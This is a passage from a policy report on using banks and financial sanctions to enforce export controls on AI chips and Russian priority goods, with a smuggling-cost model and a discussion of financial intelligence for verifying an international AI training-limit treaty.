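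A false statement to a lender would make a stronger bank fraud case. Suppose a data-center company borrows against its servers and conceals that a Chinese developer controls its main tenant. The lender could lose the rent if BIS refused a license, or the servers if the government seized them as smuggled goods. The borrower would have made its promises in a signed loan agreement, and if the lender was in New York, the fraud would have occurred partly in the United States.

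Early detection matters here as much as proof. HSBC found the contractor payments about three years after Meng's presentation, long enough for six of the six-month training runs priced earlier. A lender that discovered a similar lie during construction could refuse the next loan installment, and its file would already contain the evidence for a prosecution.

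## What happened when banks were threatened over technology sales to Russia

In the Huawei case, prosecutors acted on payments that banks had cleared years earlier. In December 2023, the United States tried to get foreign banks to refuse such payments by threatening them with the loss of their dollar business if they served Russia's military industry. That industry was still importing electronics and machinery that Western governments had restricted. The campaign is the closest real test of using banks to enforce technology controls.

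### The priority goods

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other countries restricted exports of electronics and machinery to Russia. They then agreed on a shorter Common High Priority List of the goods that mattered most for Russian weapons, with 50 customs codes in several tiers. Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which guided weapons need and Russia cannot make in sufficient quantity. The other tiers include navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools.

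More than 200 countries use the same customs codes, so officials and researchers can follow a type of product across borders. But each code also covers civilian goods. One includes ordinary network equipment.

The restrictions worked for only a few months. Russia imported about $1.08 billion of priority goods a month before the invasion and $0.59 billion a month in the spring and summer of 2022. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) reports, from Russian customs records, that monthly imports then recovered to $1.06 billion. Imports totaled $12.5 billion in 2023.

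### The order of December 2023

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023, lets OFAC penalize a foreign bank for a significant transaction on behalf of people or companies listed for supporting Russia's military industry. OFAC can also penalize a bank that helps supply Russia with certain goods, including some bearings, optical systems and machine tools. OFAC can restrict or close the bank's US correspondent accounts or, as Orrick's *US Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia Industrial Base* (2024) explains, freeze its US assets.

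The executive order applies whether a bank acts "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). General Prohibition 10, by contrast, requires knowledge. A bank that could lose its dollar business over an honest mistake has good reason to refuse any doubtful payment.

At first the threat applied only to dealings with about 1,200 people and organizations. Koning (2024), who writes a blog about payments, points out that foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary US sanctions. OFAC ended that distinction in June 2024 by treating everyone it had blocked under its main Russia order as part of the military industry. The total rose to more than 4,000, including Sberbank and VTB, two of Russia's largest banks. Foreign banks now took a risk by exchanging payments with either one, even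 for many ordinary goods.

### Bruegel's proposal

In an April 2024 paper for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Hilgenstock and his co-authors argued that banks should be required to look for forbidden trade as well as threatened with penalties for handling it. Russia's $12.5 billion of priority imports consisted of more than a million transactions, far too many for officials to investigate before the goods arrived. But every sale has a matching payment, and anti-money-laundering rules already require banks to identify their customers, trace who owns them and report suspicions. The paper argues that banks built departments to do this work because regulators heavily fined them for failing to do it.

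Hilgenstock and colleagues would extend those duties to trade in controlled goods, with three changes:

- **Ownership.** Sanctions generally follow the 50 percent rule, but EU anti-money-laundering rules treat a stake above 25 percent as a sign of ownership. Under the stricter test, a bank would have to examine a Dubai trader in which a blocked Russian holds 40 percent.
- **Information.** Cross-border payments, including SWIFT messages, would have to carry a description of the goods. Such a description was optional even in letters of credit. Governments would also add customs codes to their control lists, so that banks could match one against the other.
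- **Priorities.** Governments would tell banks which risks matter most. The paper warns that extra suspicious activity reports could satisfy supervisors without exposing any illegal deals.

Exporters would have to make similar checks on their distributors, and pay fines if they did not.

The plan relies on Western banks handling a payment somewhere along the chain. In 2023, companies based in the sanctioning countries made 40.3 percent of Russia's priority imports, worth about $5 billion. A Western bank could see the payment for the producer's first sale, perhaps to a distributor in Hong Kong, but might never see the Russian buyer's payment two or three sales later. The other $7.5 billion came from producers elsewhere, mainly in China, and many of those sales may have involved no Western bank at all. In October 2024, BIS issued guidance asking banks to make some similar checks, but no government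 appears to have made the full scheme compulsory.

### Refused and delayed payments

Banks reacted to the December order before OFAC had punished any of them. Turkish banks halted all transactions with Russia for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers, according to *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*, a commentary from early 2024. In February, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a Chinese regional bank popular with Russian importers, stopped handling their payments. More Chinese and Turkish banks dropped Russian clients in April, according to bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*. Two years later, a source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China sometimes "stops payments" (The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026)).

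The refusals also hurt lawful trade. Turkey's exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39 percent lower than a year earlier, and Koning found them still falling in June. Priority goods can explain only a small part of that drop, because Turkey shipped an average of about $59 million of them a month in 2023, out of roughly $900 million a month in total exports to Russia. Russia's imports from the whole world fell 12.6 percent in January 2024, to $21 billion, according to central bank figures in Ukrainian News' *Russian foreign trade fell to three-year low*.

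### Priority goods before and after the threat

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. Researchers could still obtain fairly complete customs records for 2023, but for later years they have relied mostly on what other countries report selling to Russia. The table combines both kinds of data. The shares for 2021 and 2023 come from customs records and are based on where each shipment departed.

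| Sent from | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 | Evidence since the December 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning countries | 50.9% | 5.7% | Almost no direct shipments |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% | About 75% of the trade that partner countries report |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% | Still a major source of integrated circuits |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% | Total exports to Russia fell sharply in early 2024 |
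| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% | No product-level data |
| Central Asia | Not fully recorded | Not fully recorded | Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024 |

The clearest change after a warning to banks took place in India. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million a month of one tier of Indian goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024. In July Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association about the risk of sanctions. Purchases reached $137 million in August and fell to $7 million in September. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026, KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics) attributes the drop mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions. The timing fits if the August shipments were already on order before the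 letter, but a few large orders could also produce a spike like this.

Washington also warned Central Asian governments. Risinger and colleagues report that behavior there changed, but the effect can't be measured because Kazakhstan's figures are missing. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. The researchers don't link that fall to a particular warning.

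The best sign of a decline across Russia as a whole comes from *Tightening loopholes*, an investigation by the Russian exile news outlet The Insider. It found customs records of $7.7 billion of restricted industrial imports in 2024, down 30 percent from $11 billion in 2023. But Risinger and colleagues warn that the customs records available after 2023 are incomplete, so missing entries may account for some of the drop.

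Figures from partner countries have the opposite problem and understate the trade throughout. They show Russia's priority imports at less than half their prewar value for a long period, while the customs records show an almost full recovery by 2023. Month-to-month comparisons within a single country, as in India's case, are safer than relying on either total.

### What Russian buyers paid

Hilgenstock, who directs a research center at KSE Institute, ranks the December order among the most effective measures against Russia. In *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (2025), he concedes that the order did not stop the flow of goods but argues that it probably raised their price dramatically. An analysis he co-wrote the following year gives that claim less support.

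Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, calculated a monthly price per item for each customs code. They capped extreme prices, compared what Russia paid with what other buyers paid, and averaged the results, weighting them by quantity. In 2025, Russia paid Chinese sellers about 300 percent more than China's other customers did, so a component that cost others $10 would have cost a Russian buyer about $40.

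Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, and it doubled in 2023, before the order, as Chinese sales to Russia grew. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise after the order. They make no claim about what caused the markups, and their averages can mislead because one product code may cover both a cheap part and an expensive one. When they compared the prices Russia paid all its suppliers with world prices, the premium was below 50 percent for most of the war.

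Economists at the Bank of Finland found smaller markups. Fortune (2025) reports that Turkish exporters charged Russian buyers 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods than they charged others, and that sanctioned products were about 40 percent more expensive than other products. The bank also found that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76 percent in dollars but fell 13 percent in quantity between 2021 and 2024, according to The Moscow Times, so the average price roughly doubled.

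### How much of this the bank threat caused

Several studies measure what had already happened before December 2023:

- Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) compared sanctioned with unsanctioned imports before and after the invasion. Total imports of sanctioned products fell 27 percent through 2023, even after traders rerouted some of them through other countries.
- Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that Russian import prices jumped 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022. Countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products.
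- Jiao examined an earlier financial measure, the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022. After the first round, exports to Russia fell by 24.0 percent from the EU and 53.1 percent from the United States, on top of the effect of export controls. Chinese exports fell by only 4.59 percent.

Jiao's result helps explain why Washington threatened foreign banks. Disconnecting Russian banks mainly reduced trade with the countries that had imposed the sanction.

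No comparable estimate isolates the effect of the December order. When it took effect, export controls had been in force for almost two years and prices had already risen. Later declines also have other possible explanations. Russia's parallel imports (Western goods brought in without the brand owner's consent) fell by nearly half in 2025. Late that year, President Putin ordered stricter checks on goods arriving through Kazakhstan, and by November up to 10 percent of Russia's imports were stuck at the border (The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026)).

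The refused payments are therefore the strongest evidence that the threat worked, followed by the collapse in India's sales. The evidence that the threat reduced Russia's total supply of priority goods is weaker, and the price data give little sign that it made those goods more expensive.

### How the payments adapted

When large banks withdrew, some of the business moved to small regional banks, which have few dollar customers and would lose little if their New York accounts were closed. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion*, a report by the US congressional commission USCC, describes payment networks that China has set up with heavily sanctioned countries to avoid the dollar system.

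Other traders used payment agents, who pay foreign suppliers for a fee. Some used netting, which offsets debts in opposite directions. If Russian importers owe Chinese sellers $10 million and Chinese importers owe Russian sellers $9 million, only $1 million has to cross the border. Both methods add delay or expense, and banks see less of the underlying trade.

Washington rarely carried out its threat. Hilgenstock wrote in November 2025 that no enforcement action had been needed in almost two years. That overlooks Keremet Bank, a small bank in Kyrgyzstan that OFAC blocked in January 2025 for allegedly helping a sanctioned Russian bank evade sanctions. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, offered a reason for the restraint in Deccan Herald's *Why Haven't Sanctions Stopped Russia?*: "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?"

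The EU has since begun to act on its own. In July 2025 it gave itself the power to ban transactions with foreign banks that undermine its sanctions. Its July 2026 package targeted 94 banks and financial institutions, four of them outside Russia, and 14 foreign cryptocurrency platforms and service providers, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026). In April 2026 it had also restricted exports of certain goods to Kyrgyzstan, because machine tools and telecoms equipment were passing through there to Russia. That restriction applies whichever bank handles the payment.

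CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* concludes that each round of secondary sanctions on Russia displaced the targeted trade without stopping it. That fits most of the evidence, though India's September figures suggest that a warning can quickly close a particular route.

### If the goods were AI chips

Purchases of AI chips should be easier for banks to notice. Russia's priority imports in 2023 averaged less than $12,500 per transaction. A $50 million server order would be more than 4,000 times as large, and far fewer companies could fill it. But a customs code for servers would not identify the chips inside, so a rule like Bruegel's would also have to require the chip's model.

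High markups would also hurt a server buyer more than a missile maker, which can afford to pay four times the normal price for a $20 component. At that multiple, the server order would cost $200 million, and the buyer might prefer Huawei's chips or rented computing.

The threat would probably work best on banks in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because, like Turkish banks in 2024, they need dollars and do little of their business with suspect buyers. It would probably work less well on large Chinese banks. They could turn away Russian trade at little cost, since Russia buys only about 3 percent of China's exports, but Alibaba and Tencent are among the most valuable customers they could have.

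Chinese banks are also far bigger than Russian ones. KSE Institute's figures on government bonds imply that Russia's banks together hold about $2.4 trillion in assets. ICBC alone holds about three times as much. A Chinese developer that buys domestic chips with yuan does not need the foreign banks that Russian importers depended on.

AI chips also last longer than many of the parts Russia was buying. Russia uses up components as it fires missiles and drones, so a blocked route hurts it until it finds another. An AI developer can train on the same servers for years. In August 2024, the month after Adeyemo's letter, India still sent Russia $137 million of priority goods. In the same few weeks, a chip buyer could have taken delivery of two $50 million server orders before its bank stopped paying.

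## What financial pressure adds to export controls, and what it duplicates

The remote-access rule of November 2026 slowed bank lending within ten days of its release, although it is an export control and no agency had threatened the banks with sanctions. The four loans known to be in trouble total about $7.8 billion and would pay for data centers or chips serving ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba or Tencent. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* describes them:

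- Some lenders postponed a decision on $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres while they made further checks.
- One bank declined to join a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba.
- Several banks were reassessing $480 million for Aolani, a Singapore company that gets business from ByteDance.
- At least one fund refused to join a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for chips that Tencent would use in Thailand.

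The accounts come from unnamed bankers, and the Bridge loan, which lenders had only delayed, makes up about 85 percent of the total. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody had reported a canceled deal. A fall in AI shares had also made lenders nervous before the rule appeared. Still, their reaction to the rule weakens the case for a separate financial sanction. If a lender worries that a borrower without a license cannot repay, a Commerce Department rule can restrict credit without any action by the Treasury.

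### The two tools, flow by flow

Financial pressure adds most to the control of data-center construction and least to the control of China's own chip production.

| Flow | Which tool gives the better view | Which tool can stop it | What financial pressure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Export controls: the seller knows the product, buyer and delivery address | Export controls, before the goods leave | Something: a freeze can catch deposits and reach whoever funds the buyer |
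| Rented computing | Export controls, through the data center's customer checks | Either: the operator can end access, or a bank can refuse the rent | Something: bank records may reveal the real payer, and blocking would cover data centers inside the United States |
| Data-center construction | Financial pressure: lenders receive leases, contracts and budgets | Either: one withholds money, the other chips | A good deal, especially before the chips arrive |
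| Domestic chips | Neither, beyond company filings and announcements | Export controls on foreign machines, parts and software | Almost nothing while state banks lend in yuan |
| Talent | Neither, when a Chinese employer pays in yuan | Export rules, for some work by Americans | Little, unless OFAC blocks the employer |

The remote-access rule does not apply to the American data centers in the second row, which leaves a gap in export controls. If OFAC blocked a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, no American cloud provider could serve it without OFAC's permission.

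Lenders matter more in Southeast Asia than in the United States. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) contrasts the region with large American technology companies, which pay for much of their construction from cash flow and had built 48 percent of US data-center capacity themselves by June 2026. An operator in Johor that depends on outside lenders and Chinese tenants can lose both because of one decision in Washington.

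### The markup a smuggler needs

A simple model helps to separate what banks can do to smuggling from what customs agents can do. A smuggler buys chips for 1 and sells them for 1 + *m*, where *m* is the markup. Hiding the payment costs an extra *f*, for example in fees to a payment agent. With probability *q*, the smuggler loses everything. The trade makes money on average only if expected sales exceed costs:

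(1 − *q*)(1 + *m*) > 1 + *f*, so *m* > (1 + *f*)/(1 − *q*) − 1

On a $50 million order, with *f* at 5 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the smuggler spends $52.5 million and gets paid nine times out of ten, so each successful sale has to bring in about $58.3 million to break even, a markup of 17 percent. If banks become more suspicious and *f* rises to 15 percent, the break-even markup is 28 percent. If *f* stays at 5 percent but agents catch three shipments in ten, it is 50 percent.

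A one-point rise in losses (*q*) therefore hurts more than a one-point rise in fees (*f*). Banks raise *f* when they only make payments slower and more expensive, and raise *q* when they freeze a deposit or file a report that leads agents to a warehouse.

Reported prices for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips allow a rough comparison. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* carries Reuters figures for late 2025 and April 2026. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relays figures the *Financial Times* published in June, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* relays prices *The Washington Post* found in Shenzhen in November. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) repeats the December figures from the *South China Morning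 Post*. The last column gives the value of *q* at which a smuggler would break even if *f* is 5 percent.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Markup | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% | 8% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | 42% |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 175% | 62% |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% | 79% to 85% |
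| December 2026 | $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 150% to 290% | 58% to 73% |

The American prices vary so much that the exact markups are unreliable. Comparing June's Chinese price with April's American price, for instance, would cut the markup from 175 to 100 percent. Asking prices in Shenzhen may also be higher than what buyers pay. But the rise in the markup is too large for measurement error to explain. In late 2025 the markup was below the 17 percent in the example, so smugglers probably expected to lose fewer than one shipment in ten. A year later they could have lost more than half of their shipments and still made money.

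At those prices, higher payment costs alone would not end the trade. With *q* at 10 percent and the lowest December markup, *f* would have to exceed 125 percent to end it, so the smuggler would have to spend more on hiding the payment than on the chips.

Prices can be high even when enforcement is working. Reuters' sources attributed April's jump partly to the scarcity that followed the Supermicro prosecution in March. A buyer with 220 million yuan could have bought 55 servers in late 2025 but only 10 in December 2026.

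The model leaves out several things that would change the threshold:

- **Prison.** Someone who could go to prison for 20 years wants more than an average profit. Fines are less of a threat to small smugglers. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) puts a year of BIS penalties and forfeitures at nearly $420 million, but more than four fifths of it came from Applied Materials and the design-software company Cadence.
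- **Middlemen.** If three sellers in a row each need 17 percent, the last buyer pays about 59 percent extra.
- **Chinese policy.** Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Chinese customs had frozen imports of legally approved chips, which also pushed up black-market prices.
- **Buyers who keep the chips.** A developer that smuggles servers for its own use compares their price with the value of the models it can train.

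It also treats the markup as fixed. In practice, when agents seize more shipments, the chips that get through sell for more, and the higher price attracts new smugglers.

### Lenders after the chips arrive

Supporters of financial pressure can point out that an exporter loses most of its influence once it delivers the chips, while a lender keeps some until the loan is repaid. GMI Cloud would have to repay its proposed $300 million loan early if Tencent joined a US list of restricted parties, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Tencent is already on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, so the loan condition presumably refers to a different list. Under this condition, a data center in Thailand could lose its financing even if the listing itself blocked no funds.

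Citigroup and JPMorgan have reportedly added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge, which used to supply Megaspeed (Dina 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). A clause like this would fill the gap on export controls in CoreWeave's agreement.

Banks are also collecting records. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have asked data-center clients who uses their chips and what proof they have that they comply with the new rules. NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips* reports that Standard Chartered and banks in Singapore are sharing their findings with the city's financial regulator. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but he promised to facilitate US checks. American investigators might learn from these reviews, but only with Singapore's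 help.

All of this followed from an export rule, so it is weak evidence for new sanctions. Sanctions would add a way to act against an operator that has repaid its lenders and needs no more chips, since they could freeze its bank balance and its customers' deposits.

Reuters' sources said many Chinese technology companies already avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. This fear may discourage some purchases, but it also puts the servers in the names of companies unknown to investigators.

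### Lawful business that banks refuse

Banks usually have little to gain and a lot to lose from one doubtful customer, so they tend to refuse more business than the law requires. A lender that withdraws before BIS decides whether to license a data center with Chinese tenants may stop a project that BIS would have approved.

A lender to PaleBlueDot AI, an American company, is right to want legal advice about a $255 million loan for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu will use. The Business Times describes Japan as outside the new rule. That is true of the license requirement for five countries, but the limit on renting computing to Chinese companies applies worldwide. If the whole loan went on B300 servers at the April price of $550,000 each, it would buy about 3,700 chips, each faster than an H100. That would far exceed the limit, which is equivalent to 758 H100s,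 though Xiaohongshu might qualify for the exemption for recommender systems.

Banks lose less from being cautious than their customers do. Data-center loans are a low single-digit percentage of lending at DBS, OCBC and UOB, Singapore's three largest banks, and OCBC says most of its exposure is to big American technology companies. Smaller operators are more exposed to the banks' caution. DayOne, whose largest customer is ByteDance, has put a US share listing on hold.

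Officials also cannot easily undo the caution they cause among lenders. Analysts at S&P, the credit-rating company, wrote on November 24 that lenders would probably stay more careful "even if the new rule were reversed tomorrow". Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, was less worried. He told Bloomberg that a pause could be useful in a "frothy" market and that the rule would slow data-center construction without stopping it. He may be right about this rule, but an OFAC program would probably frighten banks more, because OFAC can fine them even for honest mistakes.

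### Who decides

Treasury and Commerce cooperate well on advice to companies. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025) counts 15 joint guidance documents since July 2020 and none before. The documents cover subjects such as Russia, Iran's drones and forced labor in Xinjiang, but none is specifically about AI chips.

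The institute also points out that a bank has to handle OFAC's list and the Entity List differently. The bank can easily add the Entity List to its screening software, but someone still has to judge whether each sale is lawful.

Treasury and Commerce stopped cooperating over Megaspeed, which Treasury wanted on the Entity List while Commerce held back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his deputy had "been pushing this for months", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). WilmerHale sees the same split in BIS's statement that other agencies had directed the remote-access rule.

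If the president had already issued an order allowing OFAC to block companies that divert chips, Treasury could have acted in the Megaspeed dispute while Commerce hesitated. The dispute therefore supports adding financial pressure at least as well as it supports opponents' argument that a second program would give each department more opportunity to wait for the other. An order under emergency-powers law would also avoid the doubts about BIS's authority over remote access, because OFAC's power to forbid Americans to serve a blocked party is well established.

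### Chinese countermeasures

Blocking Tencent would do far more damage than refusing it an export license. A refusal stops one shipment, while a blocking order would end Tencent's business with American suppliers and unsettle holders of its dollar notes. Beijing would therefore have more reason to retaliate, and its past responses partly support this. In May 2026, China's commerce ministry issued its first order forbidding compliance with foreign measures. It was responding to US sanctions on oil refiners, and had issued no such order during years of denied chip licenses.

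China has answered export controls in other ways. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A day after BIS released the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A truce suspends the ban on the three minerals until November 2027, but the truce on rare earths expires on January 10, 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*).

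Banks also face Chinese laws meant to punish compliance with foreign sanctions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organizations and individuals from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and it lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court. The government can freeze the Chinese assets of foreigners who help impose such measures and bar them from entering the country.

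In April 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two more regulations, one on supply-chain security and one on what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. Both took effect immediately. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that they contain few new legal ideas and mostly combine and extend tools Beijing has developed since 2020. The second regulation, however, creates a "malicious entity list". Mondaq's *China Expands Its Playbook* warns that the list can include foreign companies and their advisers, and that executives and compliance staff may be personally exposed. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of the second regulation's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion" (South China Morning Post's *How China reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*).

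Enforcement has also begun. In 2026, a Chinese court held that obeying a foreign restriction does not excuse a breach of contract, and the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for lower courts. Casares-Lauritsen argues in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that civil liability is most likely when a company goes further than foreign law clearly requires and has assets or staff that China can reach.

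Overcautious banks fit that description. Suppose a Singapore bank with a branch in Shanghai has signed a loan for a Malaysian data center whose main tenant is Alibaba. If BIS refuses the data center a license and the bank then withholds the next installment, it can cite a specific American decision in its defense. Its defense would be weaker if it stopped paying during the 90-day transition merely because it was nervous, though a Chinese court might find against it in either case. Most of the refusals reported in November appear to involve loans that banks had not yet agreed to make, so there was no contract to breach.

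A bank or chip seller may need supply-chain data from China to find out who controls a data center's customer, but collecting it carries some risk. Casares-Lauritsen includes the supply-chain regulation among the laws that can penalize a company for doing so.

Nvidia and the server makers face these laws too. Financial pressure would involve more companies with a lot to lose in China, such as HSBC and Standard Chartered, and would leave them to choose which government to disobey.

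### Licensing the sale and punishing the payer

Washington has also approved sales of H200 chips to some of the companies that a sanctions program would be most likely to target. Alibaba has approval for 75,000, which would cost about $1.7 billion at the roughly $23,000 a chip that Lenovo charged in the Gatekeeper case. A 25 percent tariff on the full price would bring the government more than $400 million. If OFAC blocked Alibaba, Nvidia would need a separate OFAC license to complete the sale. Without one, the government would lose the tariff.

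Bessent does not seem to want that. In November he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" for the older chips, the Associated Press reported. Three days later, Commerce put Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on the Entity List over the risk of diversion. These decisions are consistent if the government objects to how a company obtains and uses chips rather than to the company itself. Blocking cannot easily make that distinction because it applies to the whole company.

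A narrower order could penalize people who knowingly pay for diverted chips and exempt payments for sales that BIS has licensed. Banks would then need a reliable way to match payments to licenses, which BIS does not give them now. If BIS required applicants to name the paying bank and sent that bank a copy of the license, the bank could refuse unlicensed purchases without turning away lawful ones. Even with a license, the buyer could still pass the chips to a military user after the bank had paid.

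## Using financial pressure to enforce an international AI agreement

An international agreement to limit AI training could let governments stop payments that US sanctions cannot reach. Today a Chinese state bank that lends yuan to a Chinese data center breaks no Chinese law. If China joined an agreement capping compute, the same loan could be illegal there, and Chinese regulators could demand the bank's records and stop the money. Other members would need evidence that the regulators were doing so. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

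### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

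The treaty would define a violation by the size of the training run, whoever conducts it, so banks in Shanghai and New York could enforce the same rule. But a payment doesn't show how many operations a customer's chips performed, so it could only prompt an inquiry. Under Article XI, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

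If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or "call for sanctions". It can also recommend that members use sabotage, seizure or military strikes. Except in emergencies, Article XII puts economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans before force.

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection or a call for sanctions against itself, but the other could still impose sanctions unilaterally.

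The draft treaty specifies when members must stop using force, for example once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, but it has no matching rule for sanctions. If the violation is an oversized data center, members could lift sanctions when inspectors see the chips leave. It is harder to decide when to lift them if the violation is a finished model. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, since the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. A violator that cannot prove compliance may never get sanctions relief, and so has little reason to cooperate.

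The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had rules for lifting and restoring sanctions. The UN and Western governments lifted many sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had cut back its nuclear program. If a participant later complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result. An AI agreement could copy this rule, with sanctions taking effect unless the council voted to stop them.

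### What other proposals include

Most proposals focus more on chips than on money. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that only two use financial intelligence. The paper lists financial intelligence among ways to track new chips but does not analyze it further. It also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, although Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that these may cause problems before the technical limits do. Nor does it examine how states should respond to a violation.

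Four of the eight set a limit on training: the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The rents in the table assume H100s that cost $2.35 an hour and run at 35 percent of full speed, as in the earlier example of a 10^26 run.

| Proposal | Training limit (operations) | Rent for a run at the limit | Main means of enforcement |
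|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | $1.9 million | Inspections, sanctions, then force |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | $19 million | Chip licenses that authorities can revoke, trade restrictions |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | $1.9 billion | Caps built into chips, legal liability |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | $1.9 billion | Developer licenses, inspectors, shutdown switches |

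A stricter limit costs less to violate, which makes the payments harder to notice. A bank might question a new company that spends $1.9 billion on computing, but many ordinary software firms spend $1.9 million. The strictest proposal would therefore depend more on inspectors in data centers than on banks.

Bank records could be more useful for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to conceal them. A site with 1,000 is much harder to distinguish from a hospital or an office, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. But at the $23,000 a chip that Lenovo charged in Operation Gatekeeper, 1,000 H100s would cost $23 million, and bank records could show that payment even if the building is well hidden.

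Investigators could search bank records for chip purchases made before an agreement began, since banks keep transaction records for at least five years under international standards. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to locate existing chips, including sellers' records but not bank records. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Bank records might identify some of the remaining owners, but Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

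### What financial intelligence units can share

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare payments with customs data. Governments could do some of this without the suspected state's permission. Banks could also start before on-chip monitoring is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

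Most countries have a financial intelligence unit like FinCEN. More than 170 units belong to the Egmont Group, which runs a secure network for exchanging information. One unit can ask another about a company's accounts or send it a tip. The recipient usually needs the sender's permission to pass the information on or use it in court.
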